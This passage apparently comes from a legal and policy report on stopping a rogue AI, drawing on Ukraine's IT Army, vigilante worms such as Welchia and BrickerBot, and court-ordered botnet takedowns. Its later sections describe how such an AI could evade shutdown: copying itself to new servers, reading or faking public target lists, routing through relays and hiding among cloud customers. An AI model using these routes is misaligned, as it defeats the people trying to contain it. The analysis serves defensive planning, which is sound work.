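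Wider powers could also make companies slower to ask the volunteers for help, because the same people could later enter their systems without permission. Companies already hesitate to show outsiders how their networks are built, and the 2013 study found no duty on Estonian volunteers to keep what they learned about a company's systems confidential. An AI developer would have particular reason to worry, because a volunteer with access to its servers might be able to copy the model and might work for a competitor.

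Giving the volunteers offensive powers would be a much bigger change than giving them a power to disconnect, because they would be attacking machines on the state's behalf, and some of those machines would probably be abroad. *Harnessing volunteers in cybersecurity and defence under international law* discusses the Estonian unit and Ukraine's IT Army as examples of states drawing on civilians for cyber defence. The IT Army's volunteers joined during a war without vetting. The Estonian unit is valuable partly because, in peacetime at least, people have little reason to confuse it with the IT Army.

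A narrow extension therefore seems easier to defend than a general one. The government agency would decide which machine to disconnect and take responsibility for any damage, while volunteers would do the work and keep a record. Estonia could first give its volunteers a duty of confidentiality like Michigan's, which would make hosts more willing to give them access.

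## The IT Army of Ukraine

Ukraine set up its IT Army in about two days, during Russia's invasion, and invited anyone in the world to attack Russian websites. Unlike the Estonian unit, the IT Army did not vet or train its volunteers. It is the best evidence so far of what a large crowd of volunteers can do to other people's servers, and of how hard they are to control.

### The call for volunteers

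Ukrainian officials had talked about a volunteer cyber force for several years before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, partly because of Estonia's success with one. But they had no plan ready, and Ukraine had no military cyber command. Soesanto (2022), in *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a study for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, credits the idea for the IT Army to Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur. Aushev pitched it to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, within two days of the invasion.

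On 26 February Fedorov announced on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter that Ukraine was creating an IT army. The Ukrainian-language posts asked for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers as well as security specialists. But the first task, posted on the new Telegram channel that afternoon, was to attack 31 websites of Russian banks, businesses and government bodies. Volunteers could use any method, including flooding the sites from many machines at once. About two hours later the ministry made the same appeal on its own channel.

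### From target lists to automated tools

In the early months, the channel posted new targets most mornings. A post usually gave a website's address and the technical details needed by tools that flood a site with traffic. Other groups copied these posts, often without naming the source. On 18 March 2022, the channel listed a Chechen ministry's newspaper, and the details appeared in another chat three minutes later and in five more channels and chats by evening.

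Volunteers with little technical skill could open a web page that sent requests to the targets while it stayed open. One such page, Play for Ukraine, included the number puzzle 2048, and its developers said one player could send 20,000 requests an hour. More skilled volunteers followed instructions for installing old flooding tools on free trial servers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Meanwhile, programmers were writing tools that needed much less attention. One of them, Death by 1000 Needles, fetched the day's targets automatically, and its manual was addressed to people willing to let the IT Army manage their computers centrally. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) also mentions a tool that let volunteers hand over access to their cloud accounts for coordinated attacks.

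Automation made it easier to point all the volunteers at the same server, but they knew less about what they were doing as a result. Play for Ukraine did not tell its players which sites they were attacking, so they could not notice a mistake in the target list.

The IT Army also had an inner team, which ran more difficult operations that the public channel and chat did not discuss in advance. For example, the IT Army says it stole the list of people who had signed up for Rossgram, a Russian imitation of Instagram, and sent them a fake version of the app. Soesanto infers that the team probably consisted of Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel, partly from the skills the operations required and partly from security-camera footage of Russian soldiers that the IT Army published two months before the Ukrainian police and security service used it.

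In March 2022, the ministry took credit for creating the IT Army. Pia Huesch, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, notes that the Ukrainian government has repeatedly denied controlling the group, even though it called for the volunteers, gave them instructions and benefited from their attacks. Ukraine's degree of control matters legally because a state can be responsible for what volunteers do under its direction.

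### How many people took part

The usual figure of 300,000 members comes from the Telegram channel, which peaked at 307,165 subscribers on 26 March 2022. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 volunteers. But anyone could subscribe without committing to anything. According to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*, some subscribers were just curious and others were Russians who wanted to see what the hackers would do next.

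Other figures suggest that far fewer people were active. The IT Army's official chat, where volunteers helped each other with technical problems, had about 3,200 members in June 2022. The makers of Liberator, a flooding tool that supported the campaign, claimed more than 100,000 downloads but only 3,000 to 6,000 users at any moment. The Russian foreign ministry said that more than 65,000 people from abroad regularly took part in attacks in May 2022, though it had an interest in blaming foreigners. The number attacking at any one time was probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands, but Soesanto concludes that even the IT Army did not know its size.

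### What the attacks achieved

The flooding campaign's clearest success was against EGAIS, the Russian state system that tracks alcohol from producer to shop. A volunteer suggested it three times in early April 2022, pointing out that shops and distributors were legally required to confirm deliveries through it. The channel listed EGAIS on 2 May and kept it a priority until 12 May. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that a large-scale failure of the system had stopped producers and distributors from shipping alcohol for the May holidays.

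The inner team's most destructive known operation in the first months was an attack on RuTube, a Russian video site, on the eve of the 9 May Victory Day celebrations. The IT Army says it changed the administrators' passwords, blocked the cards that opened the server rooms and deleted dozens of petabytes of data. The figure for deleted data comes only from the attackers, but RuTube was offline for almost three days. By 14 May the site seemed to have restored everything from backups.

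These cases were exceptional. Vu and colleagues tried to measure the wider campaign by comparing the IT Army's target lists with data from decoy servers. Attackers sometimes bounce traffic off badly configured servers to multiply it, and the decoys record the intended victim when someone tries to use them this way. Between February and June 2022, the channel promoted 2,291 IP addresses as targets, and 707 of them (31%) appeared in the decoy data.

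This figure could be too high or too low as a measure of the volunteers' work. Some of the matching attacks happened on days when the channel had not promoted the target, and somebody else may have carried them out. But the decoys cannot detect traffic sent straight to the target, such as the traffic from pages like Play for Ukraine. Same-day matches peaked at 22, on 19 March. The study found almost no connection between the lists and defacements, in which hackers replace the contents of a website. Only 59 of 3,845 listed targets matched a defacement, and none did so on the day the channel promoted it.

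The effects mostly did not last. Flooding attacks on Russia rose sharply on 2 March, reached 1,137 victims on 6 March, and fell away after about a month. Instructions posted on the channel between mid-May and late June drew about a quarter as much engagement from volunteers as those from early March. The organisers also seemed to be running out of ideas, since they often told people to keep attacking the previous day's targets. By early 2023 the channel had fallen to about 200,000 subscribers.

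The IT Army nevertheless continued after this loss of interest. The Record reports that it later shifted to more important targets, such as telecoms companies, large banks and payment systems. In a subsequent article for the journal *Survival*, Soesanto judges that the group adapted well and could still recruit people and run campaigns. This is compatible with Vu and colleagues' findings, because automated tools and a professional core could have kept the campaign going after most volunteers lost interest.

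Serhii Prokopenko of Ukraine's National Cyber Security Coordination Center told The Record that volunteer attacks had forced Russia to spend resources on defending itself instead of attacking Ukraine. The claim seems plausible for the first weeks, but it comes from one side in the war, and nobody has measured the effect.

### Harm to civilians and trouble with the crowd

Most of the IT Army's targets were civilian, including banks, shops, online pharmacies and food delivery services. Vu and colleagues found that the group often chose food delivery and entertainment services as weekend targets, when more people would be at home using them. On 14 March 2022 it listed Asna, a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies, as a target. Eight days later another volunteer group found two more of Asna's internet addresses and told its members to attack them until one o'clock.

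Pro-Russian groups such as KillNet and NoName057(16) carried out similar attacks on Ukrainian and Western targets. When Russian nationalists flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, Western governments criticised Russia for failing to stop them. In May 2022, by contrast, the IT Army and Fedorov received two awards at a cybersecurity forum in Poland. Soesanto argues that the West was discarding its own legal position for political reasons. Ukraine's case is different because it was defending itself against an invasion, but Western governments will now find it harder to object when another state encourages its own volunteers.

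Many volunteers also broke the law of the country they were in. Vu and colleagues mention a Czech university where hundreds of users attacked Russia over the network for a week. Someone in Manchester who played the 2048 game knowing what it did would probably have committed the section 3 offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which has no exception for helping a friendly country. Liberator's makers nevertheless promised users "legal and white methods". In May 2022 the IT Army's website listed IPStress, a business that sold flooding attacks, as its partner. On 31 May US authorities announced that they had seized IPStress's domain in an operation unconnected with Ukraine.

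The organisers had trouble directing the crowd as well. Volunteers argued for weeks about whether to attack QIWI, a Russian payment service. One objected that people needed it to send money to Ukraine, while others had already begun attacking it on their own. The organisers did not list QIWI as a target on the channel until 29 March. On 4 April they acknowledged there that allied groups chose their own priorities, but the next day they used the IT Army's website to ask volunteers "not to launch independent attacks on other targets". One hacker told Vu and colleagues that some friends had tried to help the IT Army and then switched to the Russian side because they felt badly treated.

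It wasn't clear to outsiders who spoke for the IT Army. The Twitter account ITarmyUA had about 45,600 followers, and many supporters of the hacker movement Anonymous took it for the official one. It was an older account that somebody had renamed, and Soesanto found no sign that the IT Army was connected to it.

Render-Katolik, in *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the volunteers could later use their new skills for worse purposes. The Australian Army Research Centre asks whether a government should disband such a group after a war or absorb it into a formal organisation. Absorbing it would mean vetting many people whom nobody has met.

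### What the law of armed conflict says about the volunteers

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, distinguishes between combatants and civilians. Combatants, who are mainly members of a state's armed forces, may attack military targets. An enemy that captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and cannot prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Civilians do not have this immunity from prosecution, but the enemy may not attack them.

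An IT Army volunteer working from home, in Ukraine or abroad, is normally a civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2023), explains that international humanitarian law does not itself forbid civilians from hacking military targets, but does not protect them from prosecution for it either. A state that captures a civilian hacker may treat the person as a criminal or a terrorist.

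Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out the three-part test from the Red Cross's 2009 guidance. An act must meet all three conditions:

- **Threshold of harm:** it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
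- **Direct causation:** it causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** its specific purpose is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

A volunteer who disables a server that the Russian army uses to direct its units probably meets all three conditions. Someone who supplies a small share of the traffic probably does too, because the flood is a joint operation. A volunteer who slows down a pizza chain's website probably fails the first condition, since the army loses nothing and nobody gets hurt, and therefore keeps civilian protection. A court at home could still convict the server attacker and the website attacker of the same crime.

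If there is doubt about whether a person is a protected civilian, the enemy must presume that they are, but the enemy also makes that judgment. On 1 March 2022 Russia announced that it would strike the Ukrainian security service and a military psychological operations unit because of "information attacks", and it bombed both the next day. These were state bodies rather than volunteers, and as of June 2022 Soesanto knew of no air strike on Fedorov's ministry, but a hacker in Kyiv could still reasonably worry about being attacked too.

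Saito and colleagues point out a gap in the test that matters more with AI. Suppose a volunteer gives a team of AI agents a broad goal and leaves them to choose the steps that cause the harm. The volunteer has not caused the harm in one step, and the rule on joint operations assumes that the other participants are people. The volunteer would therefore fall into the same category as a weapons manufacturer, whose work does not normally count as direct participation. A person could do far more damage this way than by flooding a website and still keep a civilian's protection.

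Anyone who carries out an attack may target only military objectives. An "attack" here means an operation reasonably expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to injure or kill people. Breaking in only to read information does not count. Flooding a shop's website for an hour is debatable, because the site goes down but works again afterwards. Wiping RuTube's data looks more like an attack, although the Red Cross says only that the law "arguably" protects civilian data.

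### The Red Cross rules and the hackers' replies

In October 2023 Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati of the Red Cross condensed the existing law into eight rules for civilian hackers in an armed conflict:

1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.
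4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things that people need to survive, such as drinking water systems, or that could release dangerous forces, such as dams and nuclear power stations.
6. Do not threaten violence in order to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break the law of armed conflict.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

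The IT Army's conduct in 2022 seems to conflict with several of these rules. The fourth rule covers any operation, not only an "attack" in the legal sense, so even briefly flooding a hospital's network with traffic would break it. A pharmacy network might well count as medical too. The Red Cross's examples of incitement include sharing technical details that help others attack civilian institutions, which describes much of what the Telegram channel posted.

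Rodenhäuser and Vignati also list four obligations of states. A state is legally responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It must not encourage civilians to violate the law of armed conflict, must take feasible steps to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations. A government therefore breaks its obligations if it ignores its citizens' hacking because the victims are on the enemy's side.

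The first response to the Red Cross's rules was discouraging. PC Gamer's *Red Cross issues rules of engagement to war-focused hacker groups* quoted one reply in its headline, "why should I listen to the Red Cross?", which a commentary in The Strategist attributes to Killnet. Attitudes had apparently improved within about a month, when The Conversation's *Governments and hackers agree the laws of war must apply in cyberspace* reported agreement in principle. But a hacker group gives up very little by agreeing, and Saito and colleagues note that there is no mechanism for enforcing the rules against civilian hackers.

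### Ukraine's unfinished cyber force law

*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep civilians away from hostilities where feasible. A state that does use them should bring them into its armed forces, or at least tell them about the risks and their obligations. Ukraine has been trying to do something like the first since December 2024, when its parliament registered bill 12349 to create Cyber Forces within the armed forces.

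Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada (2025), passed the bill at first reading on 9 October 2025, with 255 votes in favour. The bill would let civilian specialists join the Cyber Forces as reservists for the duration of an operation. SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026) adds that successful operations could earn rewards of more than a million hryvnias.

The bill then stalled. In January 2026 the staff of the National Security and Defense Council brought together the army, the defence ministry, military intelligence and members of parliament to speed it up, and in February the General Staff announced that it was ready for its second reading. In June it was still waiting for that reading. On 10 November Viktor Taran, a Ukrainian serviceman, complained in the opinion article *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* (Taran, 2026) that parliament had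 just given initial approval to a space force that did not yet exist, while the bill for cyber units already fighting remained stalled.

Passing the bill might not settle the volunteers' status. It would give Ukraine a vetted reserve with a chain of command, which is a big improvement on a Telegram channel. But according to NV's *Ukraine moves to form Cyber Forces within Armed Forces* (2025), the reservists would not have to obtain military status. This would make it easier to recruit people with civilian jobs, but the reservists would not necessarily be combatants, and might struggle to claim a soldier's immunity if captured.

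### Why wartime law does not cover a rogue AI

The IT Army is a precedent for a government asking the public to attack hostile servers and the public doing so, but attacks on a rogue AI may fall under different law. The law of armed conflict applies only to acts associated with an armed conflict, and Rodenhäuser and colleagues describe the parties to such a conflict as states or non-state armed groups. An AI that acts for neither is not a party, however much damage it does. Volunteers who attack its servers are not taking part in hostilities, because there is no enemy party to harm and therefore no belligerent nexus. They are civilians breaking into or flooding somebody's computer in peacetime, and ordinary computer-crime law applies to them.

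A rogue AI would be hard to classify as an armed group itself, because the law developed for organised groups of people engaged in sustained armed violence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were organised in a sense, since hundreds of them coordinated through a message board, but breaking into a company's servers falls far short of armed violence. If an AI were killing people on a large scale, governments might well argue for extending the concept to cover it.

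Even that extension would not give volunteers legal permission to attack. The law of armed conflict gives combatants immunity from prosecution, but an IT Army volunteer lacks it even in a war between two states. Declaring an armed conflict with an AI might help a government justify using its soldiers, but a volunteer would still be a civilian whom a prosecutor could charge. The host's server would also remain a civilian object unless the AI's use of it made it a military objective.

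The law of armed conflict could become relevant if a state at war used the AI against its enemy, or if the AI escaped from a military system and kept running on an army's servers. Volunteers who attacked those servers just to stop the AI might not meet the belligerent nexus condition, because they would not be trying to help the other side, but the army that owned the servers could easily disagree. The law of armed conflict would then expose volunteers to more danger without making their actions any more lawful at home.

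The practical experience applies to a rogue AI somewhat better than the law does, but most of it is discouraging. Flooding a rogue AI's server would hold it back only while the volunteers kept attacking, and in 2022 the main wave of attacks on Russia lasted about a month. Deleting data did not keep RuTube down for long either, because it had backups, and a rogue AI with a second copy elsewhere could recover much faster. A public target list would also warn the AI, which could read it as easily as the Russian subscribers did and move before the attack began. The AI could also publish a false list under a convincing name and trick the volunteers into attacking an innocent host.

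A crowd might be good at finding things out. The idea of attacking EGAIS came from an ordinary subscriber who understood how the Russian alcohol trade worked. People with such local knowledge could help trace the owners of hijacked machines and warn them, which would be legal.

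## Vigilante worms and court-ordered botnet takedowns

Warning the owners of hijacked machines is legal, but many owners ignore the warning or don't know how to act on it. Some programmers have therefore repaired or disabled strangers' computers without asking. Companies and police forces have done much the same with a court's permission. The technical steps are sometimes almost identical, so comparing the two is a fair way to judge what difference the permission makes.

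### The Welchia worm of 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. Somebody then released another worm, Welchia, apparently to clean up after it. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2003), Welchia exploited the same flaw, removed Blaster if it was there, and tried to download Microsoft's patch. Its author also set it to delete itself at the start of 2004, according to the company blog Smarter MSP.

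To find new machines to infect, each copy of Welchia sent out a stream of short "are you there?" messages, and many copies doing this at once clogged their networks. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm slowed web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs almost to a standstill. InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* describes similar congestion at the State Department. Smarter MSP adds that the department's visa processing suffered and that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand.

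The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was preparing to install it that week, and Smarter MSP says that Blaster had not infected its network. Welchia's author skipped the testing, and the worm did more damage there than Blaster had. Welchia also crashed a Windows service on some machines and left a file-transfer server on every machine it infected, which made those machines less secure. Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver, 2003).

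Welchia's author probably meant well but had no way to test the worm on a network as large as the Navy's. The author also couldn't easily recall the worm after releasing it, and the Navy had no one to contact.

### BrickerBot

By 2016 the worst problem was cheap internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. Attackers were hijacking them, controlling them together as botnets, and using them to flood websites with traffic. That November, someone calling themselves The Janit0r or The Doctor started a project named Internet Chemotherapy to deny attackers these devices. Its main tool was BrickerBot. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* explains that the program scanned the internet for vulnerable devices, broke in, and overwrote their storage with random data. This left the devices unusable, or "bricked".

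BrickerBot's author claimed to have tried securing devices before resorting to wiping them. Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* relays an April 2017 interview in which he described 84 routines for securing devices against botnets. He called wiping "Plan B", for devices too badly designed to protect.

In that interview, BrickerBot's author claimed to have destroyed more than 2 million devices, and on retiring in December 2017 claimed more than 10 million. Nobody has independently confirmed either figure. *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) notes that the security company Radware discovered BrickerBot through its decoy devices. These recorded 1,895 attempts in four days, so the attacks were real, but attempts on decoys are weak evidence of how many devices BrickerBot destroyed. In the largest incident with a figure from outside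 the project, about 60,000 broadband modems, less than 1% of the final claim, stopped working in India in July 2017, and the author took credit.

This harmed households and their internet providers, while the manufacturers that had sold the insecure devices lost nothing directly. A family whose router stopped working had probably never heard of botnets, and it went without internet until someone replaced the router.

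Someone might want to do the same to routers that relay a rogue AI's traffic. That would cut off more households, and the AI would only need to find another relay.

### How Microsoft gets a court to cut off a botnet

The computers in a botnet find their command-and-control servers through web domains or fixed internet addresses. Anyone who takes over those domains can cut the computers off from the servers without accessing them. Microsoft first did this in February 2010 to Waledac, a botnet that it believed could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. A federal judge in Virginia granted an order that cut off 277 domains (Cranton, 2010, *Cracking Down on Botnets*).

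A recent example is Microsoft's case against Amadey, a tool that helps attackers get into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords from them. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) lists the court papers, which make it possible to follow the case almost day by day:

1. On 10 June 2026 Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in federal court in Miami. It did not know the operators' names, so it sued "John Does 1-5".
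2. On 11 June the judge granted a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendants. The same day, the judge let Microsoft start demanding evidence early, which can help to identify them.
3. The companies that register and run web domains had to transfer the listed domains to Microsoft or disable them, and to preserve everything associated with them.
4. Once a company controls a domain, it can point it at a safe server of its own, called a sinkhole. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole, which sends no commands but records their addresses.
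5. On 24 June Microsoft made the case public and notified the defendants online. They had 21 days to respond or risk losing by default. Microsoft used telecoms companies to reach the owners of infected computers.
6. On 7 July the judge issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that normally stays in place until the case ends.

The early steps must stay secret. Defendants normally have a right to know that someone is suing them. But botnet operators could use the notice to move the botnet and destroy evidence, according to slides in the archive of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. The judge therefore acts first and lets the defendants object afterwards.

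Microsoft also needs a legal claim of its own. In a similar case, the *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia lists computer fraud, trademark law and trespass to belongings as Microsoft's grounds. Microsoft has these claims because attackers abuse its products and name and harm its customers. Hugging Face could probably have sued over the July 2026 breach because it owned the servers. Volunteers who have lost nothing would have no such claim and could only give their evidence to someone who has one.

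Cutting off a botnet does not clean the infected computers. Cranton admitted this about Waledac at the time. eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* reports that Microsoft could still see 58,000 infected internet addresses on 30 August 2010, six months after the order. This mattered fairly little, because communications within the botnet were still cut off and Microsoft had seen no new infections.

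The results in 2026 were more mixed. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that the operation disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers and cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 computers. But Microsoft had linked the two tools to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone. StealC's operators then rebuilt their network. Martin's *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (2026) reports that police took down more than 100 further StealC servers in November. Again, nobody was arrested, though the head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police argued that criminals who rebuild leave new leads.

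### The No-IP outage

The worst known mistake in a civil takedown happened under a valid court order. In June 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of domains belonging to No-IP, which let customers give a home computer or security camera a fixed web name even if its internet address kept changing. Criminals were using some of these names to control infected computers. The judge let Microsoft take over more than 20 of the domains without hearing from No-IP first.

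Each domain carried the names of many customers, most of them innocent. Microsoft planned to sort the traffic, sending requests for the malicious names to its sinkhole and answering the rest as usual. The sorting failed on 30 June, and ordinary customers lost service along with the criminals. Microsoft blamed a technical error. No-IP said Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic and estimated that about 1.8 million customers were affected. Microsoft returned the domains within days and, in a settlement on 9 July, accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

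No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it, and said it would have blocked the malicious names itself. If that is right, an email could have achieved more than the court order. Microsoft may have had reasons to doubt that No-IP would cooperate, but the judge had only Microsoft's account of this, and nobody in the proceedings had an interest in asking whether the sorting would work.

A court order did not prevent the sort of error that Welchia's author made, overloading a system that many other people relied on, but it did make the error easier to put right. No-IP knew who had taken its domains and which judge to complain to, and it got them back within days. Federal court rules also generally require a company that wants such an order to put up money for anyone the court wrongly restrains, whereas Welchia's victims had no one to sue and no money set aside for them.

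### How quickly TrickBot came back

TrickBot was a large botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft announced its legal action against the botnet on 12 October 2020, a few weeks before the US presidential election. US Cyber Command, part of the military, was running its own operation against TrickBot at about the same time. Three days after Microsoft's announcement, the security firm Intel 471 found that the botnet had resumed operations, according to SecurityWeek.

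One reason was that the order did not directly bind hosting companies abroad. In SearchSecurity's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts*, an Intel 471 analyst says the action seemed to have affected only servers in the United States, a small share of the total. Paul Vixie of Farsight Security told Fortune (2020) that the method would not scale because too many addresses were in countries that would not cooperate. TrickBot also had a decentralised backup system for reaching its infected computers.

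Microsoft kept going, however, and by 18 October it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified around the world, SearchSecurity reports. One hosting provider had acted less than six minutes after Microsoft contacted it. In November, Intel 471 (2020) described a "war of attrition" that lasted until 1 November, and thought that Microsoft had reached servers outside the jurisdiction of American courts after all.

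TrickBot's operators responded to the disruption by moving to more resilient infrastructure and relying less on hijacked routers, according to The Record. One analyst called these the biggest changes to TrickBot in two years. The disruption forced the criminals to put time and effort into rebuilding, but it also led them to make their infrastructure harder to take down.

### Police warrants that delete malware

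A civil court order usually covers the domains and servers that the attacker uses. American police with a search warrant can also delete malware from the victims' own computers.

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs these warrants. Before December 2016, agents investigating a botnet might have needed a separate warrant in each of up to 94 court districts, according to *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, a defence of the change by Caldwell, a senior Justice Department official. Since then, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches in every district, provided that agents are investigating a violation of paragraph (a)(5) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers damage to computers, and that the damaged computers are in at least five districts. A separate provision applies when agents cannot tell where a computer is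 because someone has hidden its location.

The digital-rights group CDT (2016) objected that the Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place agents will search and that these warrants could affect many innocent people. The group was right that most of the searched computers would belong to victims. Caldwell replied that the change created no new search powers and that agents would still have to show a judge probable cause.

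The FBI's best-known early use of the rule was against web shells, small programs that hackers leave on a server to control it remotely. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft revealed that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. According to the affidavit in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove them, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

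The FBI listed the exact location of each web shell for the judge and asked for 14 days from 9 April to carry out the operation. Agents planned to use the hackers' passwords to log in to each web shell, copy it as evidence, and send a command that made the server delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server, where it did not affect other files, and had briefed an outside expert on the code. The judge let them delay telling the servers' owners so that the hackers would not find out and change the web shells first.

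The operation did not fix the flaws or remove anything else the hackers had installed, as the Justice Department (2021) stressed. The FBI then emailed the owners, or their internet providers if it had no address for them. If an owner did nothing after that, another intruder could easily have broken into the server.

PlugX was a harder case because the infected computers were scattered and the FBI could not list them all in advance. The FBI attributed the spyware to Mustang Panda, a hacking group it believed the Chinese government was paying. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled one version of PlugX, and French police had control of the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia had reported on.

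According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an infected computer would contact the server, which would request its internet address. If the address was American, the server would send the self-delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it affected no legitimate files and sent no content back. The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI kept applying for new ones. By the time the ninth expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Sekoia's method also removed PlugX in other countries, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* counts 5,539 internet addresses across ten of them.

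Courts have let the FBI do more than delete malware. In a 2024 operation against Moobot, a botnet of office and home routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over, the FBI also changed the routers' firewall settings to keep the hackers out, according to the Justice Department. Owners could reverse the change. The most recent operation, in November 2026, targeted Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into their victims' computers. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), agents removed it from more than 100 servers, including some that hosted hacked websites.

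Like Welchia's author, the FBI changed software on computers whose owners had not agreed. But the FBI tested its deletion command, sent it only to computers it had identified as infected, and told the owners afterwards. The command couldn't spread by itself, so if something went wrong, the agents only had to stop sending it.

Private organisations did much of the work in these operations without breaking into anything. Sekoia supplied the means of deleting PlugX. In the Gootloader case, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers to find infected systems and alert victims. Outside experts who locate a rogue AI could help in a similar way and leave the deletion to police with a warrant.

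### If nobody is behind the AI

All of these operations targeted people, even if nobody knew their names. Suing unknown people is routine. For example, the *Preliminary Injunction Order* that Google won in 2025 against a botnet of more than ten million devices names only "Does 1-25" as defendants. But a rogue AI that escaped by accident may have no operator, and a court cannot order an AI to do anything.

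The lack of a known defendant is probably manageable in a civil suit. The victim could sue the unknown person who rented the server, seek early access to evidence that would identify them, and ask the judge to direct the hosting company to suspend the account. If the AI rented the server itself, using a stolen identity, the suit might have no real defendant. American trademark law lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself if the registrant can't be found, and Congress could create something similar for servers. In the meantime, a judge with evidence of an ongoing attack would probably find a way to grant a short-term order.

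Rule 41's five-district provision applies only to investigations of violations of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), and the version of that offence in the FBI's affidavits requires intent. If an AI broke into hundreds of computers by itself, there may have been no such crime, and the provision may not apply.

The FBI could probably get a warrant in the first days, because it needs only probable cause and could rarely rule out a human attacker that early. The warrant would become harder to justify once a developer said the incident was an accident. By then the developer could stop the AI on its own machines, but copies would remain on other people's computers, and the FBI might have lost its clearest authority to remove them. A short amendment to Rule 41 would fix this by covering damage that an AI system does without a person intending it.

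### Whether a court can keep up

Getting a judge's approval is often the fastest step. Microsoft got its order in 2026 the day after it filed, and an FBI agent could swear the PlugX affidavit by telephone. Gathering the evidence takes much longer. The FBI's operation against the web shells began 38 days after Microsoft's public warning, and the first PlugX warrant came about 11 months after Sekoia discovered the server. These delays may shrink, since Microsoft says that AI now does some of its malware analysis in minutes instead of hours or days.

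Court-ordered takedowns would have to be much faster to work against a rogue AI. TrickBot's human operators needed about three days to recover, but a rogue AI could move the small program that carries out its commands within seconds. Moving the model itself would take longer. If its files came to one terabyte, copying them would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. The AI would also need another server with enough specialised chips, and finding one might well take longer than the copying. An order that names one server could therefore be out of date before the hosting company reads it.

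A better order would describe its targets instead of listing them. The web shell warrant listed individual files. The PlugX warrant covered any American computer that contacted the server and answered its request, so it could reach computers that the FBI had not yet found. A judge could similarly authorise the removal of a rogue AI from any server that holds a copy of its model, and renew the order every two weeks. This kind of warrant should also worry CDT most, because nobody knows in advance whose computers it will reach. The order would therefore have to describe its targets very precisely.

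Cutting off the command-and-control servers would also work less well on some rogue AIs. A computer infected with Waledac did little once it stopped receiving instructions. If a rogue AI has one model directing many small programs on other machines, shutting down the model's server could stop them in much the same way. But a complete copy of the model needs no outside instructions, so someone would have to find and remove each copy separately. The copies probably wouldn't have a self-delete command either. The FBI's tests were meaningful because PlugX behaved the same way on every computer, whereas an AI might notice what was happening and respond.

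### Telling the AI from other customers

The FBI could recognise a web shell by its location and PlugX by the server it contacted. A rogue AI on a rented server may have no such identifying feature. Thousands of cloud customers run large models on specialised chips, and from outside, an AI planning a break-in looks much like one answering customers' emails. The rogue AI's connections to other machines might reveal it, but the AI or an accomplice could route them through relays.

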